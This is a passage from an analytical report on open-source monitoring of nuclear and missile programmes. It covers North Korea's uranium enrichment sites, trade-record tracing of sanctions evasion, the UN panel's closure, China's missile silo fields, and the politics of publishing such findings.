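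Kangson is now very probably an enrichment plant. If the photographs were taken somewhere else, North Korea would have to have another large hall with an annex of the same unusual shape, and nobody has found one. But analysts are all relying on the same few photographs, North Korea has not named the site, and no inspector has been inside.

Later evidence has also weakened some of the sceptics' reasoning. They expected a North Korean plant to resemble older ones, but North Korea has since installed centrifuges on both floors of its newest building. The machines in the 2024 photographs seemed to have cooling coils inside their casings, which may partly explain the missing cooling units. The annex that 38 North had taken for storage or offices contained centrifuges.

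The photographs show what was in the building in 2024, but not in 2018, when the argument started, or in 2003, when the building was new. Albright had suggested that North Korea might have built it for something else and converted it later. If so, some of the sceptics could have been right about the early years. Estimates of how much uranium North Korea has depend heavily on when enrichment began there. Lewis and Lair calculate that the main hall can make about 73 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. At that rate, it would have produced about 1.6 tonnes between 2004 and 2025, but only 0.7 tonnes if it started in 2016.

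### The missile base at Sakkanmol

Analysts and governments agreed much sooner about a missile base at Sakkanmol, but not about what it meant. In November 2018 Beyond Parallel's *Undeclared North Korea* reported that its researchers had located 13 of about 20 undeclared North Korean missile bases. Their detailed report on Sakkanmol, one of the bases closest to Seoul, used a satellite image from that March. According to The Korea Times (2018), Joseph Bermudez, one of the researchers, measured the tunnel entrance and concluded that the base could handle Scud missiles, which have a range of about 1,000 kilometres, or the longer-range Rodong.

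The report appeared five months after Kim and President Trump had met in Singapore, and the press turned it into a story about a "great deception". South Korea's government objected strongly. According to NK News' *"Nothing new" in Monday's CSIS report on North Korean missile bases*, a presidential spokesperson said North Korea had never promised to dismantle the base and had "never deceived" Trump. Lee (2018), in *Secret missile sites?*, reports that the government also said North Korea had no duty to declare such bases. South Korean and American officials said they already knew about the sites and were watching them.

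Nobody disputed the image, and nobody seriously disputed that the place was a missile base. The disagreement was about the word "undeclared", which suggests that North Korea had broken a duty to declare it. At Singapore, Kim had promised only to work towards the "complete denuclearization" of the Korean Peninsula, and the statement did not mention missile bases. By keeping the base, North Korea did defy UN Security Council resolutions that required it to give up its ballistic missile programme, but it had openly rejected those resolutions for years, so this was not deception. South Korea also had a reason to play the report down, since it wanted the talks to continue. Beyond Parallel made the more defensible claim that any final disarmament agreement would presumably have to cover these bases.

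### Measuring missiles from state media

North Korea publishes many photographs and videos of its missiles, partly to impress other governments. Analysts use these images to work out how big a missile is, how powerful its engine may be and where a launch took place.

To measure a missile, an analyst needs something of known size in the same picture. Suppose a missile lies on a truck whose wheels, according to the manufacturer, are 1.3 metres across. If a wheel spans 52 pixels and the missile 820, the missile is 820 ÷ 52 × 1.3 = 20.5 metres long. Misjudging the wheel by two pixels would change the answer by about 0.8 metres. Perspective adds another error. If the wheel is 20 metres from the camera and the missile is one metre closer, the missile will look about 5 per cent too long. These errors grow when the analyst estimates the missile's volume, which limits how much fuel it can carry. If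 the length and diameter are both 4 per cent too large, the volume will be about 12 per cent too large.

Analysts can use launch video to estimate a missile's acceleration and thrust. If this missile takes three seconds to rise its own length of 20.5 metres from rest, its average acceleration is 2 × 20.5 ÷ 3², or about 4.6 metres per second squared. The engine also has to support the missile's weight, so its thrust must be about 1.5 times that weight. An analyst can combine this ratio with the fuel volume to estimate the range, but has to guess the warhead's weight and check that nobody has slowed or cut the video.

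Analysts locate a launch by matching footage of it to satellite images, which is easiest when the launch site is distinctive. Daily NK's *From fairways to firepower* places two intercontinental missile launches in early 2022 on a taxiway at Sunan, Pyongyang's international airport.

Photographs can also reveal something about production. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 state media showed Kim at a munitions factory with about 80 unfinished bodies for the KN-23, a short-range missile. The count covers one hall on one day, so it does not give the factory's annual output. North Korea also controls what the pictures show. In May it published photographs of a new cruise missile but deliberately obscured the missile.

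### New enrichment buildings in 2025 and 2026

Once analysts were fairly confident about Kangson, they could use it to recognise other plants. In June 2025 Grossi reported that a new building at Yongbyon had similar dimensions and features. Lewis and Lair had been watching what was probably the same building. Its central hall was about 95 metres long and 24 wide. The open floors of Yongbyon's first two enrichment halls were 93 metres long, as were those of Pakistan's original halls. The similar lengths are strong evidence of an enrichment plant because A. Q. Khan had helped North Korea set up its programme.

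Beyond Parallel (2026) dates the start of construction to mid-December 2024 and says the outside was largely complete by early June 2025. By April 2026 the building had generators, fuel tanks and cooling units. Grossi expected a significant increase in capacity but said it was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, according to Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons*.

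On 3 June 2026 Kim visited a new plant for making nuclear material, and state media again published photographs. Five days later the IAEA said the interior matched the new Yongbyon building. In its August report, the agency estimated that the plant could hold up to 28 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). It could not confirm how many centrifuges were in each cascade, how well they performed or how much they were running (Financial News, *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility*, 2026). The agency also reported that the Kangson annex seemed to have started operating in January (Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*).

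North Korea then began to extend its original Yongbyon enrichment plant again. *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that work on the extension started in mid-September and its exterior was finished by late October. NK Pro had covered the work in September, two months before the agency announced it (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). Outside analysts can now find new North Korean enrichment buildings within weeks, at least at sites they already watch.

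### How much uranium and how many warheads

Estimates of what these buildings produce still differ widely, even when analysts use the same photographs. Lewis and Lair calculated before the plant opened that 28 cascades would contain 4,592 centrifuges and make 85 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. VERTIC also counts 28 cascades, but with about 9,184 centrifuges making 160 kilograms, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. The second centrifuge count is exactly double the first, which suggests that the two teams disagree about how many centrifuges make up a cascade, perhaps because of the two floors, and not about how much each centrifuge can produce.

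| Source of estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis and Lair, 2025 | Highly enriched uranium a year, all identified plants, with 28 cascades in the new one | 317 kg |
| VERTIC, 2026 | Highly enriched uranium a year, all identified plants | 375 kg |
| VERTIC, 2023 | Total produced by the end of 2023 | 280–2,100 kg |
| VERTIC, 2025 | Total produced by the end of 2025 | Up to 1,800–2,600 kg |
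| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | Warheads | About 60 |
| SIPRI, 2026 | Warheads, and material for more | About 60, and at least 90 more |

The annual totals are closer to each other than the estimates for the new plant are, because VERTIC's figure for the older plants is slightly lower. Both totals assume that every centrifuge works and that North Korea uses them all for weapons, but it may use some to make reactor fuel.

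VERTIC's high estimate of the total stockpile used to be more than seven times its low estimate. It is now less than one and a half times the low estimate, largely because VERTIC used the photographs of Kim's visits. The new range may be too narrow, because moving Kangson's assumed start date from 2004 to 2016 lowers the estimate by about 0.9 tonnes, which is more than the difference between VERTIC's high and low figures.

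38 North uses an IAEA rule of thumb that works out to 25 kilograms of uranium per weapon. At that rate, the stockpile VERTIC estimates would be enough for 72 to 104 weapons. If North Korea needs only 15 kilograms per weapon, the same uranium would be enough for 120 to 173. Plutonium would add some more.

North Korea is estimated to have material for more weapons than it has built. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in March 2026 that it had about 60 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet* (2026) gives the same figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which thinks there is material for at least 90 more. The two figures are not fully independent, because Hans Kristensen has long worked on both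 organisations' estimates. In 2017 the US Defense Intelligence Agency already thought North Korea had enough material for 60 weapons and was adding enough for 12 a year, a claim that Albright called highly controversial. At that rate, North Korea would have enough for 168 weapons by 2026, close to SIPRI's total of at least 150.

All the public production estimates cover only the plants that outsiders have identified, at Yongbyon and Kangson. In September 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said North Korea was running four enrichment facilities, according to PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons*. He may have counted separate buildings at Yongbyon as different facilities. If he did not, North Korea has enrichment plants that no outside analyst has found, and even the highest estimate could be too low.

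## Tracing nuclear and missile goods through trade records

North Korea and Iran buy some of the parts and materials for their weapons programmes abroad, and these purchases often leave records in more open countries. Governments track such purchases, some of which suggested that North Korea had a second enrichment plant. Researchers outside government can now trace some purchases too, using records that are public or for sale.

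### What the records contain

Traders declare their goods to customs under an international system of codes. Code 8526.91, for example, covers radio navigation equipment. The first six digits have the same meaning in almost every country, so a researcher can search for one type of product across many countries' records. But the codes are much broader than the entries on export control lists. Code 8526.91 could cover a missile guidance device or a car navigation set.

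A bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for a cargo, usually names the sender, the recipient, the ship and the ports. Data companies collect and sell these details where governments release them. Company registries list directors, shareholders and addresses. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and the public database Equasis lists their owners and managers.

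Court filings can contain private messages that no other public source would reveal. Prosecutors in Singapore charged Chinpo Shipping over payments linked to a North Korean ship that Panama had caught with fighter aircraft hidden under sugar. The court quoted emails in which Chinpo asked a North Korean shipping firm not to send certain payment instructions, "so as to avoid being blacklisted".

### From 39 ships to a Chinese trading group

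Researchers learn much more from these records by combining them. For *In China's Shadow* (2016), the Washington research group C4ADS and South Korea's Asan Institute started with 39 ships that UN experts or the news site NK News had linked to North Korea. They looked up the companies behind each ship, then those companies' directors, then the directors' other companies and ships. This produced a network of 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies.

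Being in the network did not mean a company had done anything wrong, and some of the links were weak. Of the 160 companies in Hong Kong, 82 used the same six firms to handle their official paperwork, but these firms can have many unrelated clients. The network had so many Hong Kong companies partly because Hong Kong's registry was the easiest to search.

One of the original 39 ships led the team to Ma Xiaohong, who chaired a trading group in Dandong, on China's border with North Korea. Customs data showed that her main company, Dandong Hongxiang, did $532 million of trade with North Korea between January 2011 and September 2015. The trade included two shipments of aluminium oxide worth $253,219. Aluminium oxide can protect centrifuges against corrosion, but manufacturers also use it in ceramics and abrasives.

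An Iranian case from 2013 involved the same material. A British company discovered that a firm it supplied with aluminium oxide had links to Iran's nuclear programme, and immediately stopped selling to it. A customs record of the earlier sales would have shown only a common industrial material, so the seller had to know who was behind its customer to recognise the risk.

### From a radio part to an arms ship

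The next C4ADS study, *Risky Business* (Thompson 2017), looked at all of North Korea's trade with China, which made up about 85 per cent of North Korea's foreign trade. It counted only 5,233 Chinese companies that had bought from or sold to North Korea between 2013 and 2016. By comparison, 67,163 Chinese companies exported to South Korea in 2016 alone. Ten firms handled almost 30 per cent of China's imports from North Korea in 2016, and one coal importer, Dandong Zhicheng, handled 9 per cent.

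Thompson concluded that sanctions on a few central firms could disrupt the whole system. That is plausible for coal, which North Korea sells in bulk to earn foreign currency. It is less convincing for weapons parts, because a small, obscure trader can ship a valuable machine tool. One suspicious shipment Thompson found was worth just $2,529.

To find such shipments, Thompson searched the customs data for 13 codes that cover goods with possible missile uses. The largest exporter of these goods in the sample was Dandong Dongyuan. The table shows the links from its cargo to a port.

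| Link | Record | What it showed | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part | Chinese customs data | Dongyuan sent North Korea $790,000 of radio navigation equipment in June 2016 | Whether it was for missiles or cars |
| Seller's owner | Chinese company registry | Sun Sidong held 97 per cent of Dongyuan | What he knew about the buyer |
| Owner's other firm | Hong Kong company registry | Sun also owned Jieshun Shipping | Whether anyone else controlled it |
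| Ship | Equasis | Jieshun Shipping owned the *Jie Shun* from 2012 to August 2014 | Whether Sun kept any control afterwards |
| Port | Ship tracking | The *Jie Shun* left Nampo, in North Korea, on 16 June 2016 | What was on board |

Egypt seized the *Jie Shun* that August and found 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under 2,300 tons of iron ore. By then the ship belonged to a company owned by Sun Sihong, who was a business partner of Sun Sidong and gave an address in the same apartment complex.

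The ship was carrying weapons out of North Korea, so its voyage is not direct evidence about the radio equipment going in. The links show that Dongyuan's owner had close ties to people involved in arms smuggling, which is a good reason to inspect his exports but does not show that this cargo was for missiles. The cargo could have been car navigation sets, since Dongyuan also dealt in cars and $790,000 would buy about 2,000 sets at $400 each.

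### Charges and sanctions

The US government acted against several of these companies, but the C4ADS studies were not always the cause. The criminal case against Hongxiang began before C4ADS published its first study on 19 September 2016. Prosecutors announced charges against the company, Ma and three other executives a week after the study, but a judge had signed the complaint on 3 August, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies*. The prosecutors accused Hongxiang of using front companies to move dollars for a sanctioned North Korean bank, and asked a court to let them seize the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts. China had announced its own investigation of Hongxiang the week before the charges, in an announcement that The Columbian called unusually explicit. In 2019 a grand jury indicted the company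 and the same four executives.

Thompson's study may have had more influence. It was published in June 2017, and in August the government sued to seize $4.1 million from Zhicheng (U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaints to Forfeit More Than $11 Million*). The Treasury also sanctioned Zhicheng and two other companies that had together bought roughly $500 million of North Korean coal, Fox Business reported. In November it sanctioned Sun Sidong and Dongyuan, and its announcement put Dongyuan's exports to North Korea at over $28 million (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Trading, Labor, and Shipping Companies and Vessels*). Thompson had calculated $28.5 million, so the Treasury probably used the study or the same customs data.

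The Treasury added that Dongyuan had exported "items associated with nuclear reactors", but did not say which items. The phrase may refer only to goods under Chapter 84 of the customs codes, whose title begins "Nuclear reactors, boilers, machinery" but which covers most ordinary machines, from water pumps to the servers that hold AI chips. The Treasury also linked Dongyuan to front companies for North Korean weapons organisations, which would be much stronger evidence if it had published its basis for the link.

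Courts can demand more proof than sanctions officials do. In May 2017 Singapore's High Court overturned Chinpo's conviction under North Korea sanctions rules because prosecutors had not shown that its payments could reasonably be expected to help the nuclear programme directly. The court upheld the company's conviction for transferring money without a licence.

### Comparing both sides of a trade

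If two countries publish trade figures, researchers can compare one country's reported exports with the other's reported imports. Economists call these paired figures mirror statistics. A large gap may mean that goods left for one country and ended up in another.

Suppose country A reports selling $10 million of industrial valves to country B in a year, and B reports buying only $6 million from A. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, while export figures usually do not. If these add 8 per cent, B should have reported $10.8 million, so its figure is $4.8 million short. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Perhaps $0.9 million of valves were still at sea on 31 December, and B's customs officers recorded another $1.2 million under the code for pump parts, which leaves $2.7 million. Those valves might have passed through a free port in B on their way to a lawful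 buyer elsewhere, in which case B might not count them as imports. Exchange rates and a government's decision to keep some sales confidential can also create a gap. If none of these explains the remainder, the researcher can look for the companies that shipped the valves.

North Korea publishes almost no reliable trade figures, so researchers have to check its partners' reports against other evidence, such as satellite images. The Security Council lets North Korea import 500,000 barrels of refined fuel a year and requires suppliers to report their deliveries. For 2024, suppliers reported about 300,000 barrels. But the BBC and the Open Source Centre, a British research group, used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal between March and October that year. They estimated that the tankers had collected more than a million barrels.

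That is about 23,000 barrels a visit. The tankers may not have been full, but the total would fall to 300,000 only if they averaged less than 7,000 barrels. An innocent explanation is even less likely because the reported figure covers the whole year and includes deliveries from a second country.

Thompson had only Chinese data, so he asked the Peterson Institute for International Economics to compare it with other sources. The institute found some of the usual discrepancies in trade data but none large enough to undermine the study.

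### How traders hide shipments

Owners can rename a company or set up a new one faster than governments can sanction it. In the 2016 study, 58 per cent of the Hong Kong companies with a known start date were no more than five years old. Ships are easier to follow because each keeps the same identification number for life. In 2011 the US Navy intercepted a ship called the *MV Light*, which it suspected of carrying missile parts to Myanmar. The ship later sailed as the *Victory 3* but was identified by its number.

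Exporters normally choose the customs code for their own goods, and customs officers open only a small share of cargoes, so a search by code will catch careless or honest traders more often than smugglers who lie. Captains can also switch off their AIS transponders. C4ADS found long gaps in the signals of many ships linked to Hongxiang. A faulty transponder can also cause a gap, so researchers look for satellite images of the ship in port.

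Governments can withhold trade data. Thompson's count of 5,233 companies depended on detailed Chinese customs records, and nobody outside China could repeat it if Beijing stopped releasing them. These methods are weakest when a government does the smuggling. Russia has brought in North Korean missiles mostly by rail and military aircraft, and those shipments have no bills of lading for data companies to sell.

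### The UN panel that Russia closed

For about 15 years, China, Russia and the United States all contributed to a single public account of how North Korea evaded sanctions. The Security Council created a Panel of Experts in 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test. Its eight members included nationals of all three countries. They collected evidence from governments, company registries and shipping databases, tried to agree on a text, and submitted it to a committee of all Council members. Politics still affected the reports. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to change one.

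The panel's work on the *Jie Shun* shows why its reports were useful. Egypt gave details of the cargo, and the panel's 2017 report named Fan Mintian, a Chinese businessman, as the holder of one of the ship's safety documents. Thompson then connected Fan to the company that had run the *MV Light*. American prosecutors cited the panel's findings in their case against Zhicheng. Chinese or Russian diplomats could not easily dismiss such a report as American propaganda, even if they disputed its findings.

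The panel published 20 reports before Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, and its mandate ended on 30 April. By then it had begun to investigate North Korean arms shipments to Russia, and three of its experts had examined missile debris in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv and concluded that the missile was North Korean. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October to continue the work. The MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) says that Russia closed the panel to avoid scrutiny. The MSMT's members are opponents of Russia, but the timing of the veto supports their claim.

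That first report relies heavily on information from an unnamed "MSMT participating state". One such state said Russian ships carried up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 2024. The report also gives the Open Source Centre's estimate of 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. The Centre counted fewer types of ammunition, which may explain part of the difference. By March 2026 it had raised its estimate to between 8 and 11 million since mid-2023, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Other researchers can check the Centre's work but cannot check the unnamed government's.

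In its second report, in October 2025, the team said that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency in nine months (Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*). Its third report covered North Koreans working abroad, who earned up to $800 million in 2025, according to Newsroom America. Before publishing MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team warned 35 countries, invited them to respond, and printed the replies that contained substantial new information. This was sensible, especially since the team admits it could not verify every media report it used.

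North Korea dismissed the team as a "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). In October 2026, the 11 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean hacking and overseas workers (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

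### What the panel's closure cost

Outsiders kept finding evidence after the closure. The head of the Open Source Centre briefed the Security Council in April 2026, and in June a South Korean human rights group and the British research group Data Desk reported that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered with help from shipping networks in China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). But Russian and Chinese experts no longer have to help write an account of such evidence, and their governments can reject the new team's reports as the work of their rivals. Security Council Report notes that some Council members seem to feel the team lacks the panel's authority.

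The panel's achievements were limited. It reported that North Korea had exceeded its fuel limit every year since 2018, but the violations continued. The panel also depended on Russia's willingness to restrain North Korea. In January 2016 Russia called a North Korean nuclear test a "flagrant violation" of international law. By late 2023 Russia was importing North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, so an agreed record of sanctions violations would have included Russia's.

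The UN's panel on Iran has since closed as well. Britain told the General Assembly in October 2026 that vetoes had ended it, although the sanctions it was meant to monitor still bind every member state.

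## How governments respond to published findings

Russia was able to close the UN panel on North Korea by vetoing the renewal of its mandate. Independent research groups don't depend on such a vote, so a government that dislikes their findings has to respond in another way. Its response affects whether other governments can treat the findings as settled.

### From admission to silence

| Response | Example | Effect on the finding |
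| --- | --- | --- |
| Admit it | Iran on Natanz, February 2003 | Settles that the site exists, and lets the owner describe its purpose |
| Deny it | Iran on hidden nuclear work, December 2002 | Delays agreement until someone can check |
| Explain it away | Russia on its troops near Ukraine, early 2022 | Concedes existence and moves the argument to purpose |
| Say nothing | China on its missile silos, since 2021 | Leaves existence undisputed but confirms no details |
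| Hide the activity better | North Korea on its reactor's outflow pipe, 2013 | Leaves the old finding intact but makes the next one harder |
| Use it against a rival | American officials on China's silos, 2021 | Spreads the finding but makes it look partisan |

A government is safer explaining an activity away than denying it, because another image may disprove a denial. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Erik Gartzke and Bryan Early observed in Good Authority that President Vladimir Putin had not denied the military build-up on the border. He claimed only that it was not preparation for an invasion, and no satellite image could disprove that claim.

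Silence does less harm to a finding than denial, because rival governments can share a fact without ever mentioning it.

Governments also respond to findings about sites in other countries. South Korea played down the report on the Sakkanmol missile base because it wanted talks with North Korea to continue. In 2026, the United States asked satellite companies to withhold images.

### China's missile silo fields

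In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center, found about 120 construction sites in the desert near Yumen, in north-west China. Shelters hid most of the work from above, but analysts recognised them because they had seen the same kind at a Chinese missile training area, where silo parts were visible outside. Lewis and Eveleth (2021) add in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that some images showed round pits before the shelters went up. Trenches connected what may be launch control centres to groups of ten sites.

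The field covered about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres). A high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles, so Eveleth would have needed at least 24. He would also have had to know where to look first. He used Planet's daily 3-metre images instead.

Other analysts soon found two more silo fields. On 26 July the Federation of American Scientists reported 110 silos near Hami, and on 12 August a US Air Force research institute published images of at least 29 in Inner Mongolia (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*). China previously had about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles. The three fields can hold up to 320 more (Korda, 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*).

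The Chinese government said almost nothing. Its foreign ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation at Hami. Hu Xijin, who edited the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, had recommended something similar in Global Times' *WashPost-quoted researcher amateur to say suspected silos are for DF-41* (2021). He thought the reports were meant to press China into revealing its nuclear plans, and advised it to "neither confirm nor deny" them. Chinese military observers were more dismissive. They argued that such silos would be too vulnerable to attack, as Liu and Huang reported in *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?*

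Chinese media also claimed the silos were part of a wind farm, according to 5 Dariya News' *Is China building nuclear missile silos under the guise of windmills?* Hu's column did not make this claim, and even said China had good reasons to build silos. But the idea lasted, and the Pearls and Irritations opinion piece *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy* argued that the structures were "most possibly wind turbine foundations", partly because large renewable energy projects were close by.

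James Lewis, an engineer who compared a year of satellite images, did find a wind farm under construction near the silos, apparently meant to power them (Futurism's *What's the carbon footprint of mutually assured destruction?*). But the wind farm does not explain the silos. Turbines need cable trenches, but builders do not normally put a shelter over each foundation or space turbines 3 kilometres apart. The opinion piece allowed a year or two between laying a foundation and putting up the turbine, but Korda's team was still monitoring the sites as silo fields in January 2026. Chinese officials do not seem to have adopted the wind farm story, so they lost little when it became implausible.

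Silence may also have had a military purpose. Jeffrey Lewis strongly suspected that China was building more silos than missiles, while Eveleth was neutral. In the late 1970s the United States had planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which to attack. If China put 12 missiles in Yumen's 120 silos, an attacker would have to target all 120 to be sure of destroying the missiles. This strategy works best if rivals can count the silos but not the missiles. Some analysts cited in Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* say China may even have wanted outsiders to find the fields.

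The number of silos is a poor guide to the number of warheads. If China fills between a tenth and all of the 320 silos, and each missile carries one or two warheads, the fields will hold between 32 and 640 warheads.

### The Pentagon's later figures

The US government probably knew about the silos before Eveleth did. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos suggest in *Good Authority* that it kept quiet to protect its intelligence sources or to avoid domestic pressure for a tougher China policy. After the second field became public, US Strategic Command all but confirmed it on Twitter. The command's head called China's build-up a "strategic breakout", and Republicans in Congress used the findings to demand faster modernisation of American nuclear weapons.

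In 2024 the Pentagon reported that China had loaded at least some of the silos. In December 2025 it said China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with DF-31-class missiles, which would be about a third of the total. Korda's team had not found enough evidence in commercial images to corroborate this. He thinks the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications.

If the Pentagon is right, Lewis and Eveleth correctly identified the silos but were wrong to expect the newer DF-41 in them. Hu had mocked that guess, arguing that there was no point in putting a mobile missile in a silo. But the DF-31 also has mobile versions. China came closest to confirming the DF-31's use in silos when it displayed a canister marked "DF-31BJ" at a military parade in September 2025. The J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo.

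Filling a third of the silos is consistent with Lewis's shell game, but also with a plan to fill them all gradually. The Pentagon favours another explanation, that China wants to be able to launch these missiles before an incoming attack reaches them. According to Andrew Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within about 90 seconds of its launch and get a warning to commanders within three to four minutes. Launching that early would also answer the Chinese observers who thought silos too vulnerable to be worth building.

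When asked about the loaded silos, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not discuss the details and accused the United States of seeking a "pretext" to speed up its own nuclear upgrade (The Edge Singapore). By then China was disputing American motives and no longer had much reason to dispute the silos' existence, which is close to a shared fact. The number of missiles inside remains an American intelligence estimate that outsiders cannot check and China will not discuss.

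### Effects on public opinion

Political scientists have tried to measure the effects of such findings. An early study, by Sean Aday and Steven Livingston in *Geoforum* in 2009, used Iran's nuclear programme to examine how commercial satellite images empower advocacy networks and the media. Its title describes non-governmental groups as "intelligence agencies". One case cannot show how often such groups have this much influence, and Iran may be unusually favourable because the institute that published the Natanz images also had confidential sources.

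Experiments can better isolate the effect of the images. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) reports survey experiments that gave people different information and compared their answers. Commercial satellite images that supported a government's claim strengthened its effect on public opinion, and images that contradicted the claim weakened it.

Public reaction to satellite images matters most where leaders depend on public support. President Trump said in 2018 that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat, but after further images of its missile sites he had to acknowledge that its arsenal had grown. The survey experiments are weaker evidence about China, where the government can limit what the public sees. Even in a democracy, people outside the surveys also hear officials' replies and may forget the image within a week.

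### When publicity weakens a rule

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argued in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicizing a violation can also weaken the rule that was broken. They said governments that learn many others are cheating may expect less disgrace if they cheat too, and a government that learns a rival is building a bomb may want one for its own defence.

Suppose a powerful state that wants to stop the spread of nuclear weapons discovers that country A has a secret programme. If it keeps quiet, A's programme continues and there is a 10 per cent chance that A's neighbour B will start one on suspicion alone, for an average of 1.1 programmes. If it publishes, A may give in to pressure, which leaves no programmes. But if A refuses, there is a 60 per cent chance that B will follow, for an average of 1.6. If *r* is the chance that A gives in, publishing is better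 only if 1.6 × (1 − *r*) < 1.1, which means *r* must be above about 31 per cent. If B were no more likely to respond to proof than to suspicion, publishing would be better as long as there was any chance that A would give in. These numbers are invented, but Carnegie and Carson's formal model has the same logic.

They tested it on 13 secret nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents. The United States hid what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan, and Iraq before 1990. In all five, officials thought the country would not give up its programme and that other countries might follow. In the other eight cases, at least one of these conditions was missing, and the United States shared its information. In the case of South Korea, an ally that depended on American protection, it did so discreetly, by consulting nuclear suppliers and leaking to newspapers. South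 Korea suspended its weapons programme in 1976.

The clearest example is the American effort to keep Israel's nuclear weapons from becoming common knowledge. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret. The *New York Times* reported in 1970 that American officials assumed Israel had a bomb or its parts. Washington had expected leaks, but hoped to prevent the weapons from becoming "an established international fact". Arab governments could suspect that Israel had the bomb without having to respond as if everyone knew.

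One objection is that Washington may simply have protected its friends. Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq were not American allies, but accept that friendship may have played some part, for example with Pakistan. A more serious limitation is that the documents show what American officials feared publicity would do, which may differ from what it would have done. Carnegie and Carson also recognise that secrecy has a drawback, because governments that suspect the United States of hiding violations may doubt that everyone else is complying. Such doubts may be one reason governments strengthened the IAEA's powers in the 1990s.

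Commercial satellites make it harder for Washington to keep a violation quiet, because an outside analyst may publish it anyway. The analyst may be right to publish, but unlike the government in the model, the analyst can't punish the violator and doesn't share the government's reason for keeping quiet.

The case of the Chinese silos tests only part of the theory, because the images revealed no violation. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and no treaty limited how many silos it could build. The images made the threat more vivid to American politicians, but the build-up would probably have worried Washington without them. American military intelligence had already predicted in 2019 that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade.

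### Preventing surprise and supplying targets

The case for transparency is that a government that can watch its rivals has less reason to fear a surprise attack. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010 and found that disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely when either country had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both did. The result held after they accounted for alliances, military power and distance.

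A Lowy Institute article explains that most spying stops working once the target discovers it, but a country cannot easily hide from a satellite, even one it knows about. A potential attacker therefore expects its preparations to be seen. The article also addresses the objection that satellites help attackers choose targets. It argues that when both sides know about a military advantage, the weaker side usually makes concessions instead of fighting.

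The study cannot fully separate the effect of satellites from other causes of peace. Most early satellite powers also had nuclear weapons, which gave other countries another reason to avoid fighting them. Its data also include only about a decade of widely available commercial images, so the authors call their test of those images limited.

Shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, Gartzke and Early wrote that the size of the force Russia would need without surprise "could give Putin pause". He invaded anyway, which shows that an attacker may accept the loss of surprise if it expects to win without it. But one war does not refute a statistical tendency, and early warning did give Ukraine and its allies time to prepare.

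Ukraine asked satellite companies for high-resolution images "in real time" to help its army fight, according to CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022). Gartzke and Early later wrote that knowing where Russia was preparing to strike could help Ukrainian forces both defend themselves and take the initiative.

The danger of publishing an image depends on who does not already have it. The Pentagon did not need Eveleth's help to target Yumen, but Iran had much to gain from fresh commercial pictures of American bases in 2026.

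Lin Jian's complaint about pretexts is partly fair. Some American politicians wanted new nuclear weapons before anyone published the silo images, and the images gave them a better argument. But China was building the silos, and it left American planners to assume the worst when it could have reduced the uncertainty by explaining how many it meant to fill.

### Why arms control is rare

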